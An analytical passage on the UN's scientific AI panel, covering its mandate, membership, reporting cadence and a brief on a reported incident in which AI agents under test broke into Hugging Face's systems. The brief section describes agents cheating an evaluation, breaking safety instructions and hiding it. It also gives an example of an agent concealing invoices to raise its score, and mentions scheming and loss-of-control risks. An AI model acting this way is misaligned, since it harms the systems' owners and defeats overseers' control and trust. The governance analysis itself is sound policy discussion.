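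The Panel also faces pressure from governments. Three weeks before the report, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for the developing countries, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence, while governments need assessments that take account of political realities. If the Panel satisfied only the scientists, it might produce a better report that fewer governments used.

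### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. On 21 September the Panel published its first thematic brief, on the incident. The Panel had not listed this subject among the planned briefs in its July report, which included the environment, child safety and governance instruments. So the Panel can change its plans and respond to an event in about two months.

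In July the Panel said that resolution 79/325 "explicitly" provides for briefs "in addition to" the annual report. The resolution is less clear than that, but no government is on public record as objecting to a separate brief.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The July report did not define the term. Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the capability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

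Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's distinction between ordinary mistakes and conflicting goals. An accounting agent that misreads invoices will make fewer errors as it becomes more capable. But an agent that has learned to hide unpaid invoices, because tidy accounts earn it a better score, will get better at hiding them. The Panel puts OpenAI's agents in the second group because they pursued a goal nobody had given them (cheating on an evaluation) and tried to conceal it.

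The Panel offers two explanations for the incident, which call for different remedies. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, a problem companies know how to fix. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. In that case, stronger security may work only until agents learn to plan around it. The incident is strong evidence that such behaviour can happen in a real system, but it doesn't show how often.

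For this reason, the Panel's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" seems too strong. If the company had neglected basic precautions, the break-in is weaker evidence of how well those precautions work when people apply them. The Panel was more careful about the future. It did not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

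The mandate leaves policy conclusions to governments and UN officials, who drew some the same day. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that Guterres backed the brief and that 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. Guterres also noted a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

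Panel members also tried to calm the debate. An AI researcher who had recently left Anthropic had said developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that Barral responded to a question about such statements by saying "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of the world or nothing much. Bengio wanted a rational discussion that separates what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree. The brief follows his advice by separating the incident from possible futures, but the press release issued that same day departs from it with its line about safeguards unravelling.

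## How safety-focused observers read the mandate

People chiefly concerned with severe AI risk have published little about the scope of the final mandate. Their detailed proposals came earlier. Pouget and colleagues wrote a year before the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Morse and colleagues wrote during the negotiation, and the Future of Life Institute addressed its requests to the Paris summit. The Simon Institute also seems to have published very little about the final scope.

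Other commentators mostly focused on different issues. In September 2025, Rahimi-Midani worried about who would choose the experts and whether outsiders would have a real say, and did not discuss frontier risk. Tucker and colleagues concentrated on the Panel's independence. Reporting a verdict from "the safety community" would therefore be misleading. Two articles from September 2025 come closest to one, and both are by people who study international institutions more than AI safety.

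### Two early judgments

Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute, called the Panel and the Dialogue "mostly powerless", though able to set agendas. It expressed doubt that they could raise the alarm about a looming AI catastrophe and broker the cooperation needed to prevent it, on the grounds that traditional international institutions were increasingly ill-suited to a sudden AI crisis in nuclear or biological security.

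The Panel can raise the alarm, and its September 2026 brief on loss of control came close to doing so. Brokering cooperation is a job for governments. A stronger scope clause would have helped only with raising the alarm. Much of Chatham House's doubt is therefore about the UN in general.

The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) is more hopeful. Its author, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University, led research for the advisory body that proposed the Panel. She called the yearly task "monumental" but pointed out that the UN already assesses risks in climate, hunger and nuclear safety. She wanted a method that the Panel could repeat each year so that governments could see whether their policies were working. She expected the Panel to start with global risks and perhaps add national assessments later. Her proposal did not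 treat catastrophic risk separately.

Country-by-country assessment suits some risks better than others. Fournier-Tombs reasoned that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk. This is true of hiring software, which can't discriminate where no employer uses it, but a virus engineered with AI could reach a country where nobody uses AI.

However, one of her examples could work well for severe risk. Food-security monitors rate hunger on a five-level scale, and a high enough rating can trigger help. The Panel could similarly define levels for how well AI agents break into computers, and report each year which level they have reached according to the best published tests. Governments would decide what to do at each level.

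### The favourable case

The mandate gives the Panel about as much freedom as a safety-focused reader could reasonably expect. It uses the word "risks" without a qualifier, so it covers catastrophic risks as well as minor ones. According to the United Nations, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and members can issue briefs "on topics of their choosing". Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for the developing countries, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the Panel has "broad latitude" over its methods and the form of its outputs.

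The Panel has used this freedom. In the United Nations report of July 2026, it listed loss of control first among the issues that AI agents raise. It wrote that current oversight can't adequately handle models that fake agreement with their developers' goals or scheme to pursue other ones. It added that developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the Panel said faster progress would also make loss of control more likely.

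The Panel also covered misuse. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. The Panel judged that developers have the most power to limit misuse when they keep the weights private, but that even this is "currently insufficient". It warned that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture", which many people would consider a severe risk in itself.

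This shows what the mandate permits and what these 40 people chose to do with it, but it is weaker evidence of what a later Panel would do.

### No guaranteed place for severe risk

The resolution does not oblige the Panel to mention catastrophe. None of the thematic briefs the Panel listed in July was about severe risk, and it took up loss of control in September only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

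The reply is that the freedom that let the Panel leave the subject off its list also let it respond quickly. This is a fairly good reply for dangers that first appear in small incidents, but it is less reassuring about an engineered epidemic, which might not follow a smaller incident that would prompt a brief.

The Panel could partly solve this problem itself. Oweke notes that the resolution left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to work out the rules of procedure. Without going back to the Assembly, they could adopt a rule that every annual report must include a section on severe risk. Later members could repeal the rule, but they would have to do so deliberately, and governments could ask them why.

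### Testing, war and breadth

The Panel also can't test models, because its assessments must use existing research. This looks like a serious handicap, since the Panel itself wrote that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

But permission to run tests would achieve little without special access to the models, because the Panel could only repeat tests that any university can run. Researchers can, for example, train a program to read a model's internal activity and predict whether the model is being honest. For a closed model, this requires the company's cooperation, which the resolution gives the Panel no power to demand.

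Fournier-Tombs described an arrangement that might help more. In some fields, national bodies assess risks in their own countries and report the results to the UN. If governments' AI institutes voluntarily sent their test results to the Panel, it would have more existing research to assess. But an institute might hold back results that embarrass its own country's companies.

The military exclusion keeps some routes to disaster out of the Panel's assessment, such as a war that escalates because of an AI system's mistake. Chatham House asked how the UN would treat technology with both civilian and military uses. The Panel has since answered much of that question by assessing general-purpose models and attacks on civilian systems. War remains outside its scope, so a minister who takes the Panel's account of severe risk as complete will underestimate the total. The Panel could make this mistake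 less likely by stating the omission next to any overall judgement, not only in a section near the end of the report.

The breadth of the mandate is a more practical worry. Fournier-Tombs mentions a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lists 1,600 AI risks. Divided equally among the Panel's members, that would be 40 risks each, in addition to any work on opportunities. Roughly an eighth of the pages of findings in July covered severe risks.

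The usual answer is that the Panel can rely on the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues for depth. The UN nominated a representative to that report's advisory panel, so the two efforts are already formally connected. Breadth also has some value for assessing severe risk. The Panel observed that poorer countries are more vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer resources to withstand and recover from it, which a group that only tested models could easily miss. But breadth doesn't give the Panel enough specialists to check every important study on, say, deception by AI agents.

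Some observers also worry about the panel's funding and its members' employers. Chatham House reported concerns that the secretariat would depend on voluntary funding, including from technology firms, and Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. A company might well dislike a finding that its safeguards fail. To address such conflicts, the resolution relies on members disclosing their interests and donors disclosing their contributions. The July report's blunt remarks about developers give no sign so far that members are softening their findings, though readers can't see what the members left out.

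### What a year means at the current pace

The objection that a yearly report is too slow is easier to test. The Panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks AI can complete. Over 12 months, that length would multiply by about 3.3 (2^(12/7)) if it doubled every seven months and by 8 (2^(12/4)) if it doubled every four.

In a chart, the Panel also gave two more precise estimates of the doubling time, based on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. They were 6.6 months on the longer trend and 4.6 months since October 2024.

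| Doubling time | Growth in 2 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 6.6 months | 1.2 times | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 4.6 months | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 6.1 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |

Suppose the best system can complete a task that takes a programmer ten hours, a little over one working day. A year later, the best system could complete one that takes a programmer about 33 or 80 hours, roughly four or ten working days.

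The next annual report is due ten months after the July one, but the newest test scores in the July report were from the spring of 2026. Those scores will be about a year old when the next report appears, so 12 months is the fairer period to use.

Whether this delay matters depends on the task length at which agents become dangerous. If an agent could attack a power grid once it could complete 40-hour tasks, getting there from ten-hour tasks would take two doublings, or 14 months at the slower rate and eight at the faster one. An annual report published after 12 months would give governments two months' notice in the first case and arrive four months late in the second.

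No such neat threshold exists, of course, and a system that can work for longer isn't automatically more dangerous.

Some of the Panel's conclusions will also go out of date sooner than others. Its statement that reliable methods for controlling very autonomous systems are lacking may still be true in several years, but its comparison of AI agents with human researchers could be outdated much sooner.

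A yearly report is still fast for a body of this kind. Oweke puts the UN-backed biodiversity panel's cycle at three years, and the climate panel takes longer. If the software trend somehow held over a three-year cycle, task length would grow by a factor of 35 to 512 between reports.

### How far thematic briefs help

The Panel took two months to produce its Hugging Face brief. Task length would grow by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4 in that time, so a brief produced at that speed would still describe capabilities fairly accurately. The resolution also sets no limit on the number of briefs, so the Panel can use them to avoid most of the problem caused by its own delay.

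Changing the Panel's publishing schedule can't remove a company's delay in disclosing a dangerous result. Suppose a company waits six months before disclosing that its model can disable safety systems at a chemical plant, and the Panel takes another two to write a brief. The company would account for three quarters of that delay. Over the eight months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 4.

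Briefs may also be less reliable. Oweke says they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. That is probably acceptable for a warning, as long as the Panel is clear about how confident it is. But if the Panel wrongly warned in March that a model could help novices make a virus, governments might ignore a correct warning in October.

Morse and colleagues wanted each specialist group to release its reports as preliminary drafts as soon as it approved them, with a final version to follow after consultation with the main expert committee. The Panel could publish an urgent brief this way, since it is allowed to set up working groups and nothing in the resolution forbids drafts. But members would need time to write the brief, and Oweke describes them as geographically dispersed and meeting mostly online.

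### Whether the mandate should have named catastrophic risk

If the scope clause had included the words "including catastrophic risks", the first report would probably have looked much the same, because the Panel covered the subject anyway. But a future Panel with little interest in the subject would have had to write about it, and a government that disliked a finding on loss of control would have had more trouble claiming that the finding lay outside the mandate. The UN might also have looked harder for members who study such risks.

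They wouldn't have guaranteed an alarming report. The Panel could have concluded, perhaps correctly, that fears of catastrophe were exaggerated, and said so in its section on the subject.

It is uncertain how much harder consensus would have been if the mandate had named "catastrophic risk". Oweke writes that governments could not agree on an expansive set of principles for the Panel and "adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency". He was explaining the lack of procedural rules, so this is only indirect evidence about how governments negotiated the Panel's subjects, but it suggests that every added phrase made agreement harder. The published record doesn't show any state proposing or rejecting the words "catastrophic risk".

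If one group of states had secured a mention of catastrophe, others would presumably have wanted something in return, such as a mention of job losses, bias or the digital divide, and the clause might have become a list of a dozen subjects. The unqualified word "risks" also avoids arguments about what a list leaves out. If the clause had named loss of control but not biological misuse, a government could have argued that the Assembly had considered severe risks and chosen only one of them.

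The Panel could have gone ahead without consensus, as the Assembly appointed its members over American opposition and it still started work. But a contested mandate would have been weaker, particularly if the objectors included the countries where companies build the most capable systems, because the Panel depends on what those countries and companies publish.

On balance, naming catastrophic risk in the mandate would have been a useful safeguard, but not worth a long dispute. Anyone worried about severe risk would have gained more from a guaranteed supply of test results, though there is no sign that states were close to agreeing to that.

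### Dependence on the present members

Good coverage of severe risk depends considerably on the present members. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. All 40 terms end on the same day, and the resolution has no provision on reappointment, so the whole membership could change at once. If the Dialogue were still held mid-year, an entirely new Panel would have only a few months to produce its first report, as the present one did.

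The United Nations resolution's criteria for choosing members include outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and of men and women. The rules don't mention safety. Newsday describes the current members as predominantly AI experts, but an expert on medical imaging or translation may know little about how models deceive their testers. No more than two members can have the same nationality. The United States and China have two each, so nationals of the countries that build almost all the leading general-purpose models hold a tenth of the seats. People of other nationalities work for American companies, so the cap doesn't exclude inside knowledge altogether.

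The Panel's attention to loss of control depends less on Bengio than his role suggests. No member refused to endorse the July report, including those who work on farming, culture and children's rights. Governments as different as Algeria, France and Russia had asked about severe risk or urged the Panel to sound the alarm. After the Hugging Face incident, a new Panel would also find it awkward to drop the subject entirely.

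A new Panel could more easily lose quality. People who don't know the research might write a chapter that repeats companies' claims about their safeguards or treats every alarming laboratory result as a prediction. The UN could reduce this risk by reappointing some members in 2029, if the Assembly agrees, or by giving half of the next group shorter terms so that members' terms never all end at once again. Shorter terms would require changing the resolution, which sets three years for everyone.

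### The review as a chance to change the scope

The Assembly could make such changes before then. Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, it may consider and decide on the "continuation" of the terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session. Chatham House dates the review to 2028 and the United Nations to 2027, perhaps because the session opens in September 2027 and runs for a year.

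"May" means the Assembly doesn't have to take up the question. "Continuation" is less clear, but even if it refers only to keeping or ending the terms, it is unlikely to prevent a change of scope, because the Assembly can amend its own resolutions at any time. The resolution sets no expiry date for the Panel, so if the Assembly did nothing, the Panel would presumably carry on under the present text.

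Safety-focused organisations would probably do more good by asking for more evidence and more frequent updates than by asking for the word "severe" or "catastrophic" in the scope clause. The Assembly could encourage national AI institutes to share test results with the Panel, or ask the Panel for an update on severe risk every six months. At the rates the Panel cited, the length of tasks AI can complete would then grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 between updates, compared with 3.3 to 8 with annual updates. Neither change would require the Panel to run its own tests or give policy advice.

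Reopening the text also has dangers. Rahimi-Midani quotes Iran as saying that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and reports that others quietly shared this view. The United States opposes any UN role in governing AI. A government that wanted more control over the Panel, or a narrower subject for it, could use the same review to ask for that. Someone who cares mainly about severe risk might therefore prefer to keep the present clause, which refers to "risks" without qualification, and seek improvements the Panel can make through its own rules.

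The United Nations expects reports and briefs from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to inform the review, and the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will consult governments on "common understandings" for the same purpose. The Panel has promised its first comprehensive report for 2027, so states should have at least one full assessment to judge before they decide whether to change what the Panel may study.
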